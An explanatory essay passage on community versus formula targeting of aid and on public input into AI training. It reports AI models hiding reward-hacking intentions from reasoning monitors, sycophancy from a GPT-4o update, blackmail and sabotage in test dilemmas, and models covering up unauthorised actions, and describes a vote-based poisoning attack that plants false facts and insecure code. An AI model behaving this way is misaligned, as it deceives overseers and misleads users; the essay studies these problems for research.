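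The leaders who wrote their own criteria do not seem to have used them to their own advantage either. They added considerations such as whether a household had anyone fit to work, and they missed 7 percent of poor households, compared with 20 percent under the set criteria and the same budget. Part of the improvement came from giving money to more people, including more who were not poor.

Each leader proposed an amount to keep before the group discussed it and decided. *Incentives, Administrative Capture and Preference Aggregation in Community-Based Targeting* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2025) found that groups kept more than their members had proposed individually. When the money was imaginary, the group's decision followed the most popular proposals, but with real money, members with extreme proposals had much more influence. Niger's procedure avoided this problem by having groups decide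 separately and combining their rankings arithmetically.

### When capture is more likely

Capture seems to be more common when a programme has places or money to spare. In Indonesia, formal leaders' families gained most from programmes with many recipients, and in Ethiopia, favouritism was stronger under the larger budget, which reached about 80 percent of households. In the Indonesian experiment with the largest payments per family, places were scarce and leaders' families had no advantage. The number of places may therefore matter more than the value of each one, though no study varied the two separately.

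Who can see the decision also matters. Indonesian residents knew who had attended the meeting and could read the list on a wall, but officials made their later adjustments out of sight. Visibility is probably not enough, since villagers in Malawi knew that the chief made the choices. Written rules and elections did not reliably prevent capture in these studies. Averaging the rankings is the safeguard with the best evidence, because the Niger experiment lets us compare the bias in the same committees' rankings before and after averaging.

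The harm from capture also depends on inequality. Favouring relatives does little harm to the poor when the relatives are poor too, as in Malawi, but it would do much more in a village where a few families owned most of the land. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model suggests that capture would also be more common in such a village.

### Capture of an AI system's criteria

People who rate a language model's answers rarely have relatives who stand to gain from the ratings. The greater risk is that a group skews the criteria. In Indonesia, the harm was limited because leaders' families could take only a few extra places, but a developer applies a reward model to every answer it trains on, so a biased criterion affects everyone who uses the system.

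Developers who invite the public to take part will hear mostly from people with time, interest or a grievance. Organised groups can also change the outcome. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a political question, and 55 prefer the first. The usual reward model scores the first answer higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If a campaign then sends 20 supporters who all choose the second answer, the count becomes 55 to 65 and the second answer leads by 0.17. One sixth of the participants have reversed the result without anyone breaking a rule. Whether this is capture depends on whom the 20 newcomers represent. If the answer affects them as much as anyone, they are simply taking part, and the original 100 may have been the unrepresentative group.

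Paid raters are less likely to be campaigners, because the company chooses them. Most have little stake in how the system behaves, but they have an incentive to work quickly and give answers their employer will accept. The people who write their instructions therefore have most of the control over the criteria. A handful of employees can decide what counts as a good answer even if the company hires thousands of raters from dozens of countries.

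Participants can also exaggerate. Suppose five people say how cautious a system should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5. If the person who wants 7 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, closer to what that person wants. Using the median, or middle answer, removes this incentive to exaggerate, because the median stays at 5 whether the highest answer is 7 or 10. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, even when someone has good reason to feel strongly.

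Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods of training on human preferences give raters reasons to misreport. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can pull a model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. However, with k raters, any method that never rewards misreporting can produce a result k times worse than the best one. The paper proposes a method based on medians that, under certain assumptions, leaves little to gain from misreporting and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often raters actually manipulate a model.

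Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a practical attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. A user asks a model to reply at random with either a false statement or a harmless one, and votes for the false one when it appears. If the developer later trains the model on such votes, it becomes more likely to give the false statement to people who never used the original prompt. They used this method to insert invented facts, security flaws in code and fake financial news. The attacker only needed to be able to write prompts and vote on the replies.

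Separate panels, as in Niger, could help developers notice when one group's ratings differ greatly from the others'. They would help less against a campaign that placed supporters on every panel, which is easier online than in a village where people know one another.

### Whether the designers of a formula are an elite

Defenders of participation can reply that an elite already controls the formula. A few officials or engineers choose what to measure, which data to use and how much a poorer person's gain should count. They are usually richer than any village head and further from the people affected. Amsterdam's welfare recipients could object to Smart Check but had no power to stop it. If capture includes control over the criteria, the designers have captured the process from the start.

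Capture means that people with power over a decision use it for their own benefit, and defenders of formulas have a good answer to that charge when the formula allocates welfare benefits. A statistician in the capital will not receive a payment meant for poor villagers, and a fixed formula gives the statistician's relatives the same score as anyone else with the same type of roof and motorbike. If the government publishes the weights, outsiders can check them, which they cannot do with the private motives of everyone at a meeting.

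But designers can benefit in less obvious ways. A ministry may prefer a definition of poverty that keeps its budget small, and a company may train a system towards whatever keeps customers paying. Such a company is more like the Ethiopian leaders, who set their own share before dividing the rest, than a statistician with nothing to gain. The charge of capture is therefore stronger against a company that profits from its own criteria than against a statistics office, and stronger still if the company keeps those criteria secret. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders check them for self-interest, but it would not give the people affected any power to change them.

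## What happens when a formula is optimised or gamed

Publishing a formula lets outsiders check it, but it also lets people see which answers would change their score. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designers care about. A proxy may match the real goal closely until someone starts using it to make choices or trying to raise it.

### What formulas do well

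A formula gives identical answers the same score, so an auditor can recalculate every score from the records, or apply a different formula to the same records to see who would gain and lose. An auditor can't check a village meeting's decisions this way, because the meeting can't be rerun.

The formula cost more to run than the meetings in the first Indonesian experiment, despite formulas' reputation for being cheap. Alatas and colleagues put the administrative cost at $146 per village for the formula and $65 for the meetings, or $153 and $110 with residents' time included. At about 54 households per subvillage, the formula cost about $2.70 per household, nearly as much as the $3 payment. Much of that presumably went on sending surveyors from door to door. Applying a formula to an extra case costs almost nothing only when the data already exist, as with hospital bills or a phone's call log.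 Many AI systems use data of this kind, so a single formula, and any mistake in it, can affect millions of people.

### Selecting hard on an imperfect score

Even if nobody cheats, choosing the highest scores picks out cases in which the errors happened to be favourable. Suppose each candidate's score P is its true value V plus independent noise N, and both V and N are normally distributed with mean zero. The average true value among candidates with score p is then

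E(V at P = p) = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If both variances are 1, it is one half. Candidates that score 2 are then worth 1 on average, and those that score 4 are worth 2, so the gap between score and value doubles from 1 to 2.

A designer who picks the highest-scoring of 10 candidates gets, on average, a score of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the gap between score and true value also grows, from 1.1 to 2.3.

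This does no harm if the designer only needs to pick the best candidate, since halving every score leaves the order unchanged. A regression like the one behind a proxy-means test already includes the correction, on average, for households like those in its survey. But a developer who takes the winning score at face value, perhaps to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, will be too optimistic.

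The order does go wrong when some scores are noisier than others. If the noise variance is 9 in one group and 1 in the other, a score of 4 in the noisier group implies an average value of only 0.4, while a score of 3 in the other group implies 1.5. Ranking by raw score therefore puts the candidate with the lower expected value first. The smaller the share of candidates selected, the more of them will come from the noisier group.

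Noise is more dangerous when it is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose 99 percent of scores have the same noise as before, with variance 1, and the other 1 percent have errors with variance 100.

| Score | Average true value, normal noise | Average true value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
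| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

The two columns hardly differ up to a score of 4, so a test on ordinary cases would not reveal the difference. Above 4, a higher score predicts a lower true value. True values alone almost never produce a score of 6, so a candidate with that score probably has one of the large errors. If the noise follows a power law, the average true value falls back towards zero as the score rises. If true values have heavier tails than the noise, the average rises with the score, because an extreme score then mostly reflects true value.

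People who know the candidates are well placed to catch rare large errors. Neighbours would notice if a typing mistake put the village's richest shopkeeper at the top of the list for aid. They would be less likely to catch errors they share with the formula, such as judging a family's wealth by its house.

### Colombia's poverty scores

The noise in these examples stays the same whatever the designer does. When a score decides who gets money, people also have a reason to change the things it measures.

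In the early 1990s, Colombia introduced a proxy-means test that scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities did the interviews and entered the data. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

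Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no such gap.

Most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers, from which the software then calculated the score. The researchers found about 415,000 people whose families had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent had scores below 47, compared with half of the respondents in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day. The records gave all of them the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31.

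Ordinary families may also have cheated, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children. But a household could not have produced these patterns alone. The jump was also larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, which suggests politicians were trading eligibility for votes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites the published version of the study for an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

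People probably already wanted to misuse the system before the formula was released. Before 1998, when many people still thought an interview was enough to qualify, many local politicians scheduled extra interviews around elections. The public learned that eligibility depended on the score at around the time officials learned how to lower it, so the release may not explain the whole jump.

Residents could have caught part of this. The jump seems to have been smaller where there were more community organisations and where more people read newspapers, though Camacho and Conover treat this evidence as only suggestive. A neighbour who saw a posted list could have objected to a well-off family on it, but could not have seen that 45,000 strangers had given the same answers. The researchers found this pattern because the formula had left searchable records, which a meeting might not have done.

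### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesian households reportedly hide televisions and motorcycles under a cloth when the surveyor comes. Worse, people might stop buying useful things to look poor. Hanna and Olken calculated that, for a household that fully understood Indonesia's formula, losing benefits would act like a 15 percent tax on consumption.

*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the government's 2015 census of 25 million poorer households. The questionnaire asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the house in the others. The researchers also varied whether it asked about mobile phone SIM cards or toilets.

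Six months later, in a separate survey that the government did not use to allocate aid, households in provinces given the question about televisions were 15 percent less likely to report owning a flat screen. Shops in those provinces had not sold fewer of them, and the researchers estimate that false reporting accounts for at least 96 percent of the drop. The drop had disappeared a year later. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

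Households lied for a short time but kept buying televisions. This is reassuring about people's behaviour but less so about the data. Governments fit their formulas to surveys in which households supposedly have no reason to lie, yet people here seem to have repeated a lie from the census in such a survey.

The Indonesian result probably differs from the Colombian one because Indonesian households knew the questions but not the weights, and would have had to give up a television for an uncertain chance of aid years later. Colombian officials knew the exact formula and the cut-off, and could alter thousands of records at a keyboard. The Indonesian result therefore supports keeping the weights secret if the only concern is gaming. But secrecy also stops the people affected from checking or disputing the formula, so it would help to know how much accuracy a government loses by publishing the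 weights.

### A rule that expects people to respond

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured that loss in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their smartphones and paid them according to what it inferred from that use. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide how much credit to offer, and borrowers have learned to change their behaviour to get larger loans.

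The researchers assumed that people change a behaviour until any further change costs more than it earns. In the simplest case, a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and changing that behaviour by m units costs a person ½cm². The person then changes it by

m = β / c

Suppose a rule pays 2 shillings for each text message, and c measures how hard it is for a person to send extra texts. Someone with c = 0.1 sends 20 extra texts, and someone with c = 1 sends 2. If everyone had the same c, all scores would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. When c differs between people, the score becomes less accurate because it partly measures how good each person is at raising it.

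To estimate how hard each behaviour was to change, the researchers randomly offered participants money for changing particular behaviours. People found it easier to change outgoing messages than incoming ones, texts than calls, and their average talk time than how much it varied. Participants who considered themselves good with technology changed their behaviour more easily. The researchers then fitted rules that gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to fake. To compare these with standard rules, they offered rewards to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners.

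Telling people exactly how a standard rule worked reduced its performance by 23 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for rules designed to account for manipulation. A government or lender could therefore publish a formula and keep most of its accuracy, if it can run similar experiments first and people keep responding as the model assumes. The estimates are not very precise, and the weekly rewards were only about $5, roughly the size of a typical digital loan.

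Local people could help with such a design, since they know which possessions a family can move to a cousin's house for an afternoon. They might not share this knowledge if they hoped to hide possessions themselves. The experiments avoid this problem by measuring what people do, but they cannot show whether income, or whatever else the rule predicts, is the right target.

### When health cost stood in for health need

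A proxy can fail badly even when nobody games it and it predicts its target well. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the reasoning that sick people cost more.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of about 50,000 patients at one hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score where the hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme, Black patients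 had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of flagged patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Unlike the noise in the selection formula, this error has the same direction for a whole group. More data would only have made the algorithm better at predicting cost, so the remedy was to change what it predicted. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, and this cut the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent. After the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

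Patients probably could not have spotted the bias from their own scores, any more than applicants could with Smart Check. Doctors reviewed many of the cases before enrolling anyone, but corrected only a small part of the bias. Patients could have helped more if the designers had asked them, before building the system, whether people who need care always get it. Someone who had put off seeing a doctor because of the bill could have explained what was wrong with using cost to measure need, though it would still have taken a statistician to find the size of the error.

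### Over-optimised reward models

Training a language model against a reward model selects strongly for high scores and also changes the model's answers in response to those scores. It favours whatever kinds of answer score highest, including kinds nobody had seen when people made the comparisons used to train the reward model.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. Moderate training produced summaries that people preferred, but with much more training, the scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

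Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They fitted smaller reward models to its judgements. In one test, a language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed a curve:

R = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n−1)/n)

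Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83. The true score peaks at 1.00 with the best of 148 and falls to 0.75 with the best of 22,000, although the smaller model scores that last answer highest of the three.

If the noise had been normally distributed, true value would have kept rising with harder selection, only more slowly than the score. The fall in true value suggests that a reward model's errors are more like the rare large ones, so the highest scores increasingly go to answers that are scored too highly. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem less severe.

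Fresh human ratings can catch this failure, as they did in 2020, provided developers ask people about the answers the model gives after training. The old comparisons don't help because they contain few answers of the new kind. The ratings also have to measure what developers care about. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the score that kept flattery in check. The update had also done well in a trial with a small group of users, and OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

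User input was thus part of the cause. A click records that someone liked a reply but not whether the reply was good for them, and more clicks would not have fixed that. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against training AI systems to match observed human behaviour. People who respond differ from those who do not, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read or to pick the first option. A larger sample does not remove these biases. The paper favours giving systems explicit principles, chosen in advance. That avoids sampling problems, but someone still has to choose the principles, and a model can learn to satisfy the wording of a rule as readily as it learns to please a rater.

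### Penalising what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. For instance, a coding model might make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a model penalised too heavily for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning still took them but hid its intention to do so.

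Google later found the same pattern in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from the safety report Google published with the model. The run was small and was not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which went unmentioned. In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed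 shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the share of shortcuts mentioned.

A panel of citizens who read the reasoning would probably have thought the model was improving. If Google had then trained the model on the panel's approval, this would have added to the same pressure. The researchers found the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. A panel could do that only if it saw both and knew enough programming to recognise a shortcut.

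## Public input into what language models are trained to do

A company can use public judgement to shape a language model at three points. People can compare answers, and the company then fits a reward model to their choices. People can vote on written principles, which an AI model applies when it judges answers during training. Or people can say how a model should behave, and the company can use their views to revise the document that describes the model's intended behaviour.

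Three projects have each gathered input from about a thousand people or more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between model responses that Meta collected in five countries. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had Americans vote on principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that the company used to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the company's own account of the values and conduct it wants from its models.

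| Route | Who took part | What they did | Who settled the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons (Meta) | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chose the best of four answers, giving 233,319 comparisons | Nobody yet; any developer may train on the data |
| Written principles (Anthropic and partner) | 1,002 US adults | Proposed principles and voted on them | A voting rule that the researchers chose |
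| Edits to a specification (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | OpenAI, through internal review |
| Company drafting (Anthropic) | Staff, outside contributors and several Claude models | Contributed to the text | Anthropic |

### What pooled comparisons lose

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. The first answer is worth 0.2 each to Ann and Ben and nothing to Carla. The second is worth 1 to Carla and nothing to the others. If each person votes for the answer worth more to them, the first wins two to one, and the usual reward model scores it higher by ln 2, or 0.69. A developer who trains the model to maximise this score therefore gets the first answer, even though its average value is only 0.13, compared with 0.33 for the second.

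The votes show which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. In practice, people's inconsistency helps a little, because they waver more when they barely care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this with a number β, which measures how reliably people pick the answer that is worth more to them. The chance that someone prefers one answer to another follows the usual reward model's formula, but with the difference in scores replaced by β times the difference in what the answers are worth to that person. With β = 1, Ann and Ben choose the first answer 55 percent of the time, and Carla chooses the second 73 percent of the time, so the second answer wins with 54 percent of the votes. With β = 10, Ann and Ben choose the first answer 88 percent of the time and Carla almost never does, so the first answer wins with 59 percent, which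 is a worse result even though people are choosing more reliably.

The total also obscures Carla's preference. Three people who all slightly preferred the first answer could produce the same 59 to 41 split, so a developer who saw only the pooled votes could not tell that group from Carla's.

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

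(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 1.08 when β is 1 and 5.0 when β is 10. Their proof uses a population much like Ann, Ben and Carla. Imagine 20 people who get a tiny benefit of 0.01 from any of a long list of ordinary answers and nothing from one special answer. One other person gets a benefit of 1 from the special answer and nothing from the rest. With β at 10, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so even unlimited votes cannot reveal the special one, although its average value is five times that of any other. A method could perhaps find it by linking several choices from the same person, but ordinary training on pooled comparisons ignores who made each choice.

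The usual method can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that if training can move a model to any answer, the method's distortion is at most the square of the formula's value, or 25 when β is 10. Developers normally keep a model close to its original behaviour, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the best possible guarantee in every setting they studied. It trains the model towards a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes.

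These are worst cases, and the results may be better with real preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that people value an answer by adding up its weighted features. They prove that, on average, pooled training affects people as if the model answered each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. If Ann, Ben and Carla always vote for the answer they prefer, the model gives Carla's answer a third of the time. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, training without a restriction makes the model always give the highest-scoring answer, so Carla never gets hers. Depending on how hard the developer optimises, a minority's view may therefore appear in a share of the answers or in none.

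Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data. Under pooled training, some of them would be worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Pooling is only part of the problem, because some would also be worse off under a model that maximised average welfare. One model cannot satisfy people who want opposite things. The researchers could protect everyone by setting a minimum level of welfare, which lowered average welfare mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with the rest. In this dataset and three others, they did not generally find the pattern behind their worst case, in which a small group feels strongly and a large majority barely cares.

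The designer has to choose any such minimum and how much weight to give each person. A company that never discusses these weights still sets them when it decides whom to hire and how many comparisons each person makes.

### Preferences that nobody can express

Annotators can choose only among the replies they are shown. Some people who tell a chatbot about a bereavement would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, the votes cannot record the preference for a religious reply.

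Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the five countries, 15,000 people in all. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose among three answers written to reflect different values and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. In every country, people's preferences varied widely, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of the participants' preferences.

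When one model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. Models trained on comparisons between these more varied answers could also learn any of the four kinds of value, which models trained on the usual sets mostly failed to do. An AI judge picked the preferred answers, so the test doesn't show whether users were happier with the result.

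Meta therefore used the new method for most of the answers in Community Alignment. It paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that one vote per prompt would hide. The dataset gives developers better evidence about what people want, but they are not required to act on it.

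### Voting on principles

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, a survey company recruited adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match by race. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled in pilot tests.

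Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers provided 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

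To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants by how they voted, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.67. If 86 percent of each group agrees, the score is 0.74. Overall support is about the same in both cases, but only the second statement would have passed the cut-off of 0.723.

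*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, because either group could block a statement and the larger one could not simply outvote the smaller. But this protection covers only groups that show up in the voting patterns, so people with an unusual need who otherwise vote like their neighbours cannot block a statement as a group.

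The rule also favours statements that hardly anyone opposes. Even so, if 90 percent of people accepted each of the 95 ideas in the final text, the average person would reject or be unsure about nine or ten of them. Because people voted on each statement separately, nobody decided what should happen when two conflict. For example, the final text included requirements for clear and concise answers and for balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, but the compromise between them was left to the model.

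The researchers' decisions also affected the result. They stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing constitution contained that many. They also merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and removed some they thought training could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". A chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anyone, but the same statement would be a serious proposal for a model that can send emails.

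The researchers then trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics tests, and people who used both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

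### Revising the Model Spec

OpenAI's participants came from more countries, but they all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They ranked answers to sensitive questions that the company had selected, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good answer, but they didn't read the Model Spec. Three of the four answers to each question reflected different opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

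The company also gave the Spec to one of its models and asked it to rank the same answers. People agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI reads the result as broad support for the Spec, but acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes. Having the model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

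Disagreement was most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn these disagreements into proposed changes, one researcher read the responses and drafted revisions, while an automated process searched for edits that would bring the model's ranking closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people wanted a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this preference. But reading every response would be impractical with far more participants.

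OpenAI then adopted some of the changes, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. Their individual reasons thus went through several stages of interpretation, and OpenAI made the final decisions.

### How much power participants have

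Besides reviewing the 80 papers, Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who had run participatory AI projects. Many wanted to give participants real power but lacked the time or money. Some projects used stand-ins for the people affected, including algorithms that simulated their views. OpenAI took a milder version of this shortcut when it used a model to read people's explanations and judge whether they supported a proposed change.

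The review also describes a long-standing criticism of "pseudo-participation", in which people can only choose among options someone else has prepared. Meta's annotators could write many of their own prompts but chose among ready-made answers. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria, though only for questions the company had picked. The Polis vote gave people the most control over the agenda because they could propose principles.

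In terms of Coyne's three roles for annotators, OpenAI's participants supplied evidence for the company to weigh. The Polis participants came closer to having authority, since a fixed rule turned their votes into a constitution, but only for an experimental model. For its main public models, Anthropic uses its own constitution, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Outsiders contributed to that document but did not decide what it says.

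### Whether written principles change conduct

Even full control over a constitution's text would give people little influence if models ignored it. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether their model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions for AI models, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. It also described earlier research which found that a few general principles make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones give finer control over its behaviour. This is a problem for public votes, because people probably agree more easily on general principles.

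The improvement on disability in the 2023 experiment fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but one matching result is weak evidence. A less expected result was that, on political questions, the public's model matched the opinions of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well than Anthropic's version did. The researchers think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the impartiality the participants had asked for made the model sound less like them.

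In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what makes a model act on principles. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the model learns from company emails that an employee plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and recorded how often it misbehaved.

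| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, with a tenth as much text | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour alone improved the model only a little. It improved much more when the examples explained why an action was right, even if a human user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, most of the improvement disappeared, as the last two rows show.

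Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, which is still high, although the material was not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character the documents described. The researchers do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

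Success on a test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas much like those in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the methods that carried over best. Written principles can change what a model does, but how much depends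 on the training, and a company has to check the result in situations the training did not cover.

None of these studies has yet made that check for public principles. The 2023 experiment compared a public constitution with the company's but could not measure whether the models followed them, and the 2026 experiments, which did measure conduct, made no such comparison. A better test would use the newer methods to train one model on each constitution, then give both models situations where the two documents call for different actions.

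Developers can also study how models behave in ordinary use. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to see which values Claude expressed, such as whether it leaned towards emotional warmth or rigour. The company observes that no document can anticipate every value that comes up. A public panel could judge a summary of what the model does more easily than a technical specification.

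### Who should write the principles

Experts can notice conflicts between proposals that people vote on separately. Suppose three people hold separate votes on whether a model's answers should be brief, whether they should cover every side, and whether they should cite sources for each claim. The first person wants brevity and sources, the second wants brevity and every side, and the third wants every side and sources. Each proposal passes two to one, so the model has to do all three, which nobody wanted. A single drafter who had listened to all three people could have written something workable.

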